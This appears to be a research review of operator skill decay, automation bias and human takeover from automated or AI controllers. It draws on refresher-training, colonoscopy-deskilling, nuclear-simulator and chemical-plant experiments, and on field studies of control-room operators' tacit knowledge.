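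Plant operators usually have a written procedure for a start-up, but the students had none in the final test, so operators could look up some of what the students forgot. Procedures help less when the operator has to recognise which one applies or has no time to read it.

Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tested refresher training in the chemical industry, which they say has no standard for such training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one field experiment, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. The researchers assessed them at three points and found fewer errors, faster responses and better performance in emergency scenarios. In the other, 45 participants played a game at work over three sessions to train team resource management, which is how a crew communicates and uses everyone's knowledge. Afterwards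 they used those skills more and were more aware of them.

These experiments are closer to plant conditions than student laboratory studies are, and they suggest that short sessions can fit into a working day. They provide weaker evidence about skill decay, because trainees are still learning and may improve by learning something new, whether or not they had forgotten anything. To show that a refresher preserves a skill, researchers have to compare trainees who receive one with a similar group whose skill fades without it, as Frank and Kluge did.

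Klostermann and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 58 studies published between 1972 and 2019 and concluded that any refresher is better than none. Even small refreshers slowed the loss of skill, although they did not stop it. In one of the reviewed projects, the skill that faded most despite refresher practice was a simple, standardised one that operators had the most experience with, and nobody could explain why. An owner who tests operators only on difficult tasks could miss such a loss.

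### Which skills fade first

About 28 per cent of the studies that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed concerned the process industries, and 24 per cent were military. The reviewers included every kind of study design and did not combine the results into a single estimate, so their review indicates which skills fade more easily but not how quickly they fade.

Skill fades fastest for tasks with many separate steps that must be done in a set order and on time. It lasts longer for continuous tasks, in which a person keeps making adjustments, and knowledge of facts also lasts longer. By this account a plant start-up is close to the worst case, so Frank and Kluge's results shouldn't be applied to everything an operator does. Someone who can no longer start the column may still know what a reboiler is for and be able to hold a level steady by hand.

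Evidence from aviation also points against Bainbridge's expectation that the feel for adjusting a valve would fade most. Casner and colleagues (2014) studied airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation. According to Gan and Gan's summary, the pilots retained manual control better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that skill at cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy fades faster than skill at physical ones.

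If operators resemble these pilots, an out-of-practice operator would be more likely to lose track of the procedure or misread the state of the plant than to handle a valve badly. A refresher that only practised moving valves would then miss the weaker skill. However, an aeroplane responds to its controls within seconds, while a distillation column can take many minutes. Operators must predict what a slow process will do in order to adjust it, so the feel that Bainbridge described may be closer to the pilots' cognitive skills than to their manual ones. The pilots' results therefore do not refute what she wrote about chemical plants.

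Researchers also disagree about whether skill at complex tasks fades faster than skill at simple ones. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, point out that skill at complex tasks may last longer because people have to think harder to learn them. They add that this difference may partly be an illusion, because a test of a complex task takes longer and gives people time to relearn the task during the test. Frank and Kluge's start-ups were over in four minutes, so their students had little time to relearn. An operator might have more time to relearn during a slow upset, but would not during a fast one.

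Remembering a procedure is also different from coping with a fault that has no written procedure. According to Klostermann and colleagues, a good memory helped people repeat a learned task after a break but did not seem to help them adapt to a new situation. Drilling a task until it was routine did not necessarily help them adapt either. People adapted better when their training had covered how the parts of a system affect one another. In one study, some people watched a video of effective and ineffective behaviour during the break. They forgot as much as the others but coped better with a novel task.

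A plant owner who looks only at scores on a repeated exercise could therefore choose the wrong refresher training. Practicing start-ups repeatedly would prepare operators for the next start-up, but for an unfamiliar fault, the review gives more support to teaching experienced operators how the plant works as a system. It recommends that beginners start with drills, because they would otherwise have too much to take in at once.

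### How quickly skill comes back

Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that people who stop using a skill keep it but find it harder to retrieve. If so, retraining should be much quicker than the original training.

Arthur and colleagues taught 81 psychology students to respond to an explosion on a simulated oil rig, using helicopters, boats and rig workers to rescue survivors and shut off oil valves. The students sometimes worked alone, controlling everything, and sometimes in teams of three, with a role each. They trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later. Each mission lasted up to ten minutes and was worth at most 600 points.

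Working alone, the students averaged 4 points before training and 141 at the end. On their first solo mission after the break they scored 86, so they had lost about 40 per cent of their gains from training. By their third they scored 162, better than before the break. Teams' scores fell from 279 to 211, then rose to 299. The return session lasted two hours.

This fits the theory. An owner who can plan ahead could have an operator returning from two months away practise for a morning before taking charge of the column. But a fault could occur before the operator has practised. The leak in the simulated column that empties a drum in about twelve minutes would give an operator roughly the length of one mission to respond, and performance was worst in the first mission. The students also had a guide to the task on a second screen throughout, so someone without one might regain the skill more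 slowly.

Teams' scores fell 35 points from the end of training if each member flew a solo mission before the team's first mission back, and 93 points if the team went straight into a joint mission. Arthur and colleagues suggest that the solo mission helped because each student had to perform all three roles and so relearned what their teammates were doing. The extra ten minutes of play may also have helped, and only ten teams started with a joint mission. Still, crews that only practise together, with each person in their usual role, may be getting less from practice than they could. Klostermann and colleagues found no studies of refreshers for whole teams on complex tasks.

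### Long experience and recent practice

Testing students two weeks after training is a poor guide to how much skill a veteran operator retains four years after their certificate lapsed. In the experiments that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, the time between training and testing averaged 17 weeks. It ranged from less than a week to 156 weeks, which is still a year short of four years.

Researchers also cannot estimate the loss over several years by extrapolating from shorter breaks. Arthur and colleagues found that, for breaks of 40 to 169 days, scores fell by 0.6 points for each extra day away. At that rate, someone away for four years would lose more than 800 points on a test with a maximum of 600. The loss must slow down at some point, but the experiment does not show when, or how much skill is left by then.

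A veteran has also learned the job far more thoroughly than a student. Klostermann and colleagues report that people who learn a task better retain more of it, and that experience reduces decay without preventing it. Frank and Kluge make the same qualification about their own students and add that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. An operator with a lapsed certificate may have kept working in the control room, maintaining the skills used in normal running while losing those needed for start-up. Experiments in which people do not practise the task at all would overstate that operator's losses on routine work, but they may be about right for start-up if the operator has not done one since qualifying.

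Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had earlier found in simulator tests that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently.

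Haslbeck and Hoermann selected the 126 pilots at random, so the pilots are more likely to be typical of the group they came from, but how much each had recently practised was not random. Pilots who fly well by hand may enjoy it and do it more often, or an airline's routes and aircraft may affect both practice and skill. Only an experiment that assigns extra practice at random, like the one Gan and Gan propose, could rule out these explanations. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge competence by length of service. A plant owner choosing who should be on shift when the AI controller is switched off would do better to ask when each operator last ran the process by hand than how many years each has worked there.

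Real emergencies are also more frightening than laboratory tests. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, varied stress and refresher training among 76 engineering students running a simulated process. They too tested after only two weeks, so the experiment did not cover acute stress combined with a skill unused for years.

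### Doctors with the AI switched off

None of the experiments so far involved AI. The nearest evidence on professionals who work with it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Searching a moving image for small, easily missed growths is more like watching trends in a control room than starting a plant is.

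In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the clinics had the tool, whether they used it for a colonoscopy depended on the date, and the study looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

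Adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, and age and sex both affect how often people have adenomas. After adjusting for these differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 0.69 times what they had been. Other changes could have gone unrecorded, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. It found no other direct study of whether clinicians do worse without AI after using it.

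Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", since it appeared at several clinics and among most of the doctors. Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment reported by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. It is safer to call the drop a change in behavior, because the doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without AI after the tool arrived (648 of 1,382). It would be surprising if they had lost much skill in three months through lack of practice. They may have become used to the AI's help and searched less carefully on days when it was off. A before-and-after comparison of detection rates can't show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention.

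The study doesn't show that patients were seriously harmed either. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Any additional growths they missed may mostly have been the less dangerous ones.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers measured how often they found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

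| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, this group's detection rate after the AI was removed was not significantly different from its rate before the AI was introduced. They found no sign that these doctors had lost skill, or that they had kept the improvement, as the researchers had hoped. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly in any phase.

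The Norwegian doctors had more opportunity to become dependent on the AI. The experienced ones averaged about 180 colonoscopies with it, compared with about 40 for each Polish doctor, although Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 at each Polish clinic. If exposure to AI steadily wore skill away, the Norwegian group should have shown a larger loss. The Norwegian study also followed the same doctors through a third phase, so its design is better for seeing what happens after the AI is removed.

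Even so, the studies may not contradict each other. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, the interval for adenomas was 0.53 to 0.89. A modest true loss, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would fit both. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which could be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The results for the less experienced doctors come from an uneven final phase, in which three of the seven performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer.

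AI may also help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors trained with AI later had better quality measures than those trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, using past records, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Still, it suggests that AI may affect novices learning a skill differently from experts maintaining one.

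Bainbridge's remedy is some manual control in every shift. The doctors in the Polish study were still doing nearly half their work without AI, so if the AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A plant owner who schedules manual periods would therefore need to score how well operators detect faults and control the process during them, since the hours logged would not reveal a decline.

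## Simulator experiments on monitoring and taking over

In a simulator, researchers can make an automatic system fail at a moment they choose and see whether the person supervising it notices. Participants learn to run a simulated process, then supervise it while automation does part of the work. Some get more automated help than others. The automation works for long enough that people come to rely on it, and then it fails. Either it stops and the person has to take over, or it keeps running and gives wrong advice. The researchers record how long people take to react, whether they find the right cause and how well they control the process afterwards. Many also measure situation awareness, for example by asking for the current value of a reading.

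Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared five ways of dividing a navigation task between people and an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules taken from human experts. A review of aviation automation by MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the five: people worked manually, the system gave advice, the system made decisions that people had to agree to, the system made decisions while people watched, and the system worked alone. People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the system failed, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working out decisions themselves to receiving them passively.

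Such experiments are usually too short for a trained skill to fade much, so they mainly test attention and awareness.

### A life-support system with nine faults

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task much closer to control-room work. They paid 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur, including a leaking valve, a stuck valve and a defective sensor.

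When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The student must identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student controls the affected part by hand. If the choice is wrong, the alarm stays red and the student keeps controlling the part by hand until a correct repair is complete. The students also have side tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

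One group did all this without help, and each of the other groups had one of three aids. The simplest aid named the fault. The second also listed what to do about it. The most automated aid also carried out those actions, but only once the student confirmed them, so all three worked in advisory mode.

The aids improved the students' performance on fault handling and the side tasks, and reduced their workload. When the aid broke down, only students who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control. Passive supervision could have caused this, but those students had also had less practice carrying out the actions during the experiment.

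However, the students showed automation bias whichever aid they had, accepting wrong diagnoses without enough checking. Restricting an AI to naming faults might therefore keep operators better prepared to run the plant by hand without making them more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis from the aid varies widely. It was 21 per cent in one earlier experiment cited by Manzey and colleagues and 75 per cent in another, though both used essentially the same simulation. Most of those who accepted it had not checked every reading that would have shown the error. Participants who had seen the aid fail, for example during training, were less inclined to trust it unchecked. This supports inserting errors into an AI's output during simulator sessions.

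Checking a diagnosis takes some effort in this simulation. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and then shows for ten seconds, and most diagnoses need two to four readings to confirm. The researchers can see from the clicks exactly which readings each person looked at. But checking would be easier in a plant that displays the relevant readings side by side, and the error rate might be lower.

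In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three ways people come to follow an aid's wrong advice. Some don't check enough readings, some see a reading that contradicts the aid but decide to believe the aid anyway, and others open the right reading but don't take in what it shows. A plant's log would show that an operator in this last group had checked, so an owner who audits oversight by counting opened displays would overestimate it.

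Professionals also follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which airline pilots had to deal with ice on the wing or the tail. One aid indicated where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots without an aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

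In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), people with the most automated aid did better after the aid failed completely than people whose aid only gave recommendations, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. The most automated aid carried out repairs unless the participant vetoed them, which is closer to closed-loop control. However, its users had a fixed period in which to veto, so the two groups were under different time pressure.

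### What eighteen experiments have in common

Researchers compare operator aids by their degree of automation. An aid can help with any of four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher if the aid covers later stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage. On a distillation column, an AI that recommends shutting the product valve has a higher degree of automation than one that only reports a leak.

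Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argue that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which gives a rank correlation for each one. The correlation is 1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

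| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of automation is much better established than the harm to manual performance and awareness. The *p*-values for both harms come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double these values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and in five of them it was worse with more automation.

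The correlations also don't show how much performance suffers. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly, so a small but reliable delay could count as much as a disastrous one. An owner can't use a correlation of −0.34 to estimate how many more minutes an operator would need.

The problems seemed most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, but the experiments don't all agree on the level of automation at which they start. In the life-support simulation, operators had trouble with manual control only with the aid that carried out the actions.

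### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about experienced operators. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments had used people other than students. They listed the results of those four and added results from their own experiment with nuclear operators. The table gives the correlations for three of the measures, with a dash where they listed no result.

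| Participants | While the automation works | Manual performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own speciality | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Serving military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. The table doesn't contain much evidence against it either, since only the air traffic controllers have a result for taking over after a breakdown. The pilots in the table are from the icing experiment, where wrong advice harmed their decisions. Their row doesn't include this harm because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns.

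In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect directly. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. According to Wickens and colleagues, the crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. At some point a valve failed to close.

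The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear. In their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning had reported a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for awareness in what seems to be the same experiment. This means the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, which is a large effect.

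### Why the results differ

Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. A system designed to help a crew through a procedure may well help them deal with a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system itself would have had to break down or suggest a wrong step.

This is the most convincing explanation of why more automation didn't make the crews worse at handling the failure. The same distinction applies to an AI controller on a distillation column. A working AI may give the operator more time to respond to a broken pump, but if the AI itself misreads a level and drains a drum, the operator has to recognise that the system they rely on for help is causing the problem. An exercise in which only pumps break would not test whether operators can do this. In 2018, Jamieson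 and Skraaning had themselves classed the nuclear crews' results as performance under normal operation, although Wickens and colleagues read the 2020 paper as treating them as performance under failure.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, which required operators to judge how important different readings were at that point in the event. Operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Experience of the plant would help them answer even if they had not been following events. However, each crew's general knowledge should have been much the same in every condition, so it does not obviously explain why the scores rose with automation. The automated procedure may have drawn attention to the readings that mattered, which would be a benefit but would not mean that operators knew the current values.

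Another objection is that there may have been too few crews. As a rough guide, if eight crews each worked under two conditions, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences between conditions. The test could easily miss a moderate loss of performance. This could explain why the expected drawbacks did not appear, but having too few crews would not by itself make awareness rise.

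When operators were asked about problems of being out of the loop, their ratings showed what Wickens and colleagues describe as a statistically reliable trend consistent with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because the performance measures did not show the same pattern. People can feel detached and still do well, particularly when their equipment helps them handle the fault. But operators' reports that they are losing track may still be the earliest warning an owner gets.

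Expertise probably explains part of the difference. When an aid stops, students who learned the process a few hours ago have little to fall back on, while a licensed operator knows how the plant behaves. But expertise is not complete protection, because the airline pilots were experts and still followed bad advice. A fair test would give students and licensed operators the same task and the same failure. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a programme that collects data on nuclear tasks from novices, operators and formerly licensed operators. The last group is especially relevant where certificates have lapsed.

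The nuclear participants also worked in crews, while many laboratory participants work alone. A colleague may notice what one operator has missed, but each person may also assume that someone else is watching. Slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, include a finding from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme, that the effect of a handheld device on how well people understood the process depended on their role in the crew. An average for the whole crew could therefore hide one member who had lost track. The nuclear experiment did not compare crews with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much teamwork helped.

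The written procedures the crews followed may also have helped, because they tell people what to look at next and so may keep them involved even when a computer does much of the work. They would help less in events they do not fit. Andersen (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, cites studies showing that most real events in nuclear control rooms included atypical conditions. If procedures are why the crews did well, the result may not hold for many of the events in which a plant most needs its operators.

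Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic complaint is that complex equipment can't be ranked by degree of automation at all. A process plant combines interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences, and an operator may have some on and others off. They describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes. The owner of a column with simple loops, a model predictive controller and an AI above them would learn more by asking what the operator must do if each part fails than by giving the whole column a level.

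The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that more automation always makes professional crews perform worse. They don't show that crews can catch the automation's errors, because it made none. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings and say the question remains open. The pilots' results are a better guide to how operators respond to wrong advice, although pilots have less time to decide than most plant operators.

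### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help for operators in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, and the analysis covered 87 of them. One group had an ordinary alarm system. A second had one that filtered out less important alarms, and a third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the filter, the procedures and an AI that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation.

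Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start, so the participant also had to adjust a pump to keep the pressure up. The hardest was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant was assumed to have repaired the cooling.

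With the two tank faults, participants who had the AI reacted sooner and brought the pressure back faster than those who had only the filter and the on-screen procedures. Fewer alarms went off, and for the nitrogen supply fault the consequences were also less serious. But failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups for any of the three faults.

During the alarm flood, the AI made little difference, except that participants acknowledged more alarms. Participants with the simpler alarm filter failed less often in the flood than those with the ordinary alarm system, although they set the cooling less accurately. Amazu and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so a few of the weaker results could be due to chance. Still, an owner worried about alarm floods has at least as much reason to improve the alarm system as to buy an AI adviser.

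As in the nuclear experiment, the faults in these comparisons were in the plant, and the aid helped people deal with them. The results show how useful correct AI advice can be, but not whether people would notice incorrect advice. A follow-up could keep the same plant and faults but have the AI sometimes identify the wrong valve as the cause. The researchers could then measure how many people followed the advice, how many checked it and how long each took to recover.

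Plant owners could collect some of the same evidence from real upsets. Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's logs to measure, among other things, the time until a participant switched a valve to manual and the number of alarms acknowledged. A plant's distributed control system can also record much of this. But someone would have to work out from the records what the right response had been, which is easier in a simulator because the researchers chose the fault.

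Electricity grid operators are beginning to use AI advice in real work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool offers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to keep operators from relying on it too much or too little.

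Grid control also offers a way to score an experiment. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", which is the deadline for solving a problem minus the time the solution needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator has eight minutes to decide, so an operator who spots a wrong recommendation after five minutes can still correct it, but one who spots it after ten needs a faster remedy. A score based on this limit would be more informative to an owner than the average time people take to notice an error.

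### Whether explanations help people catch errors

None of these experiments shows that an AI's explanations help people detect its mistakes. The AI in the formaldehyde plant explained the consequences of a fault, but it also detected the fault early and shortened the procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues give a plausible reason for showing evidence on both sides, but no measurement of how many errors operators catch.

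*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a more encouraging nuclear power study. Operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts of it were running, how those parts worked and how they interacted. This information tells operators what the automation is doing, but they still need an independent reading to catch a wrong diagnosis.

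The life-support experiments suggest why explanations may help less than expected. People who accept a diagnosis without looking at the readings may not read an explanation carefully either, and a plausible explanation of a nonexistent fault could persuade them not to look further. Someone who has noticed that the readings contradict the diagnosis but is inclined to trust the AI might benefit more, if the explanation shows which sensor the AI relied on.

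To test whether explanations help operators catch bad recommendations, researchers could give operators a mix of right and wrong recommendations and randomly choose which ones come with an explanation. They would need to count how often operators rejected good advice as well as how often they caught bad advice, because an explanation that made people doubt everything would also lead them to catch more errors. Another group could see an independent reading beside each recommendation. If that group caught just as many errors, the explanation would add little.

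### What a few hours leave out

Automation fails far more often in these experiments than it would in a real plant. Suppose a participant sees one failure in a four-hour session, while an operator who works 1,700 hours a year sees one every two years. The participant would see failures 850 times as often. Participants who expect a test may also be unusually alert, and might catch a failure that an operator on a quiet night would miss.

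Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more than a period in which it worked well. Any measurements taken after the first failure in a session are therefore of people who have been warned. The experiments don't show how long the warning's effect lasts, so we don't know whether an operator who saw the AI controller fail in training would still be checking it a month or a year later.

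Boredom is also hard to reproduce in a simulator. MITRE's review describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler (2014) in which 18 airline pilots reported that 21 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight included no emergency or unusual event. A plant operator works years of uneventful shifts, some of them at night. The operator also knows that shutting down a healthy plant costs money, while stopping a simulated one does not.

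Repeated tests of the same operators would come closer to measuring the effect of years of supervision. The NRC already records how licensed crews perform in training scenarios in a database called SACADA. The owner of a chemical plant could do something similar on a small scale by testing every crew on comparable faults before installing an AI controller and every year afterwards, including some faults in which the AI itself is wrong. The owner would need to compare the results with those of similar crews at a plant without an AI controller.

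## Field studies of what operators know but do not write down

A simulator can contain only what its builders knew about the plant. Operators know other things, such as which gauge reads low in cold weather, and often nobody has asked them to write these down. Researchers who want to study this tacit knowledge have to watch operators work in the control room.

### Nuclear operators on an ordinary shift

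Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear power stations in the 1990s and published their full account in 2000. One station had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had a newer one with slightly more computer equipment. The researchers studied periods of normal operation, when people often picture the operator's job as a vigilance task, waiting for a rare signal.

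They found something closer to problem-solving. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that operators at both stations adapted the panels to their own needs. They reduced or removed meaningless changes, made important information stand out, and used the instruments to get information the designers had not meant them to provide. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006) mention in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* that the Canadian operators changed setpoints and alarm levels for these purposes.

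Suppose an operator of the simulated distillation column suspects a slow leak from the drum below the condenser. The operator could set the low-level alarm just under the current reading, as a reminder to check again well before the level became dangerous. But unless someone mentioned the change at the handover, the next shift might not know that the alarm no longer had the meaning given in the manual.

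These operators looked for particular things and knew why, unlike the people in the laboratory work Bainbridge cited, who stared at dials until their attention gave out. But Roth's account describes how the operators monitored and doesn't measure how many faults they caught. Their strategies depended on knowing which changes were meaningless. An AI controller might move the valves in ways an experienced operator has never seen, and a vendor might retrain it and change the pattern again. The operator would then have to relearn what normal looks like.

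For *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. These operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older rooms, but usually had to carry them out through different actions. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, from the same research programme, adds that computer-based rooms require operators to know more about the interface. An operator who qualified on analogue panels may therefore know what to look for but not how to get the screens to show it.

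Carvalho and colleagues recorded five crews from one nuclear plant for 40 hours, 24 in the control room during a shutdown, tests and a start-up, and 16 in a simulator. In the control room, four observers each followed one licensed operator, who carried a recorder in a pocket. During the shutdown, the foreman was supposed to read the procedure aloud while two operators carried it out. He walked over to their workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

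The crew also needed a boiler, because a reactor that has shut down no longer supplies steam. About three hours before they needed it, the outgoing foreman said boiler 1 was being tested. Two hours later, the crew believed the test had finished, and their own foreman called the boiler "theoretically" available. A junior crew member nevertheless decided to start boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested. He had heard from workers out in the plant that there was a scaffold beside boiler 1. Boiler 2 failed to start. The supervisor sent him to look, and half an hour later he reported that the scaffold was no reason to leave boiler 1 off.

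The closed work permit had correctly shown boiler 1 as available. What the operator had heard was also true, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Unwritten knowledge includes mistakes, and an owner who tries to preserve it will also preserve some of the mistakes unless someone checks it.

Sometimes the written instructions conflicted. The shutdown plan told technicians to begin testing instruments just after the reactor tripped, at 23:30, but the test procedure required a cold reactor, and cooling would take at least six more hours. To choose between them, the supervisor needed to know why the reactor had to be cold, so he sent the technician to find out which conditions the test really required.

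### Pulp mills before and after the screens

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes people who had recently lost direct contact with their work. According to her website, she conducted multi-year studies of factories, offices and other workplaces that had just moved to computers. In the pulp mills she studied, operators moved from the plant floor to screens in a control room. She argues that they had to give up action-centred knowledge, which people gain and use through physical work.

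Two men who used to run an old papermaking machine at Frogmore Mill in England recalled judging how it was running by listening to the vacuum box and the boiler, watching how taut the paper was, and feeling it for moisture. When something seemed wrong, they turned a knob or pulled a handle, then listened and felt again. An operator at a screen can see the moisture as a number if a sensor measures it.

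The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* quotes two workers Zuboff interviewed. One told her that the change was "like driving down the highway with your lights out" while somebody else worked the accelerator. The other thought that anyone who did what the computer said was no longer responsible for the result. Zuboff interviewed people in many kinds of job, so these two may not have worked in a mill, but the second worker's attitude would be worrying in anyone who is supposed to overrule an AI controller.

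People also learned things from screens that they could not have learned on the floor. At a mill that Zuboff called Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same cost and price data as managers, and used it to make profitable changes to the process. Zuboff's book describes gains like this as well as losses, and Burton-Jones suggests in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that later researchers have told only part of its story.

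An owner can try to limit the loss by involving operators in the change. Weikert, Persson and colleagues (1993), in *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry*, describe a case in the Swedish pulp industry where operators took part in the computerisation, and list the operators' mental picture of the process among the things such a change affects. Operators who help design the screens can ask for the cues they rely on, but only those they know they use.

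### What people can still learn beside an AI controller

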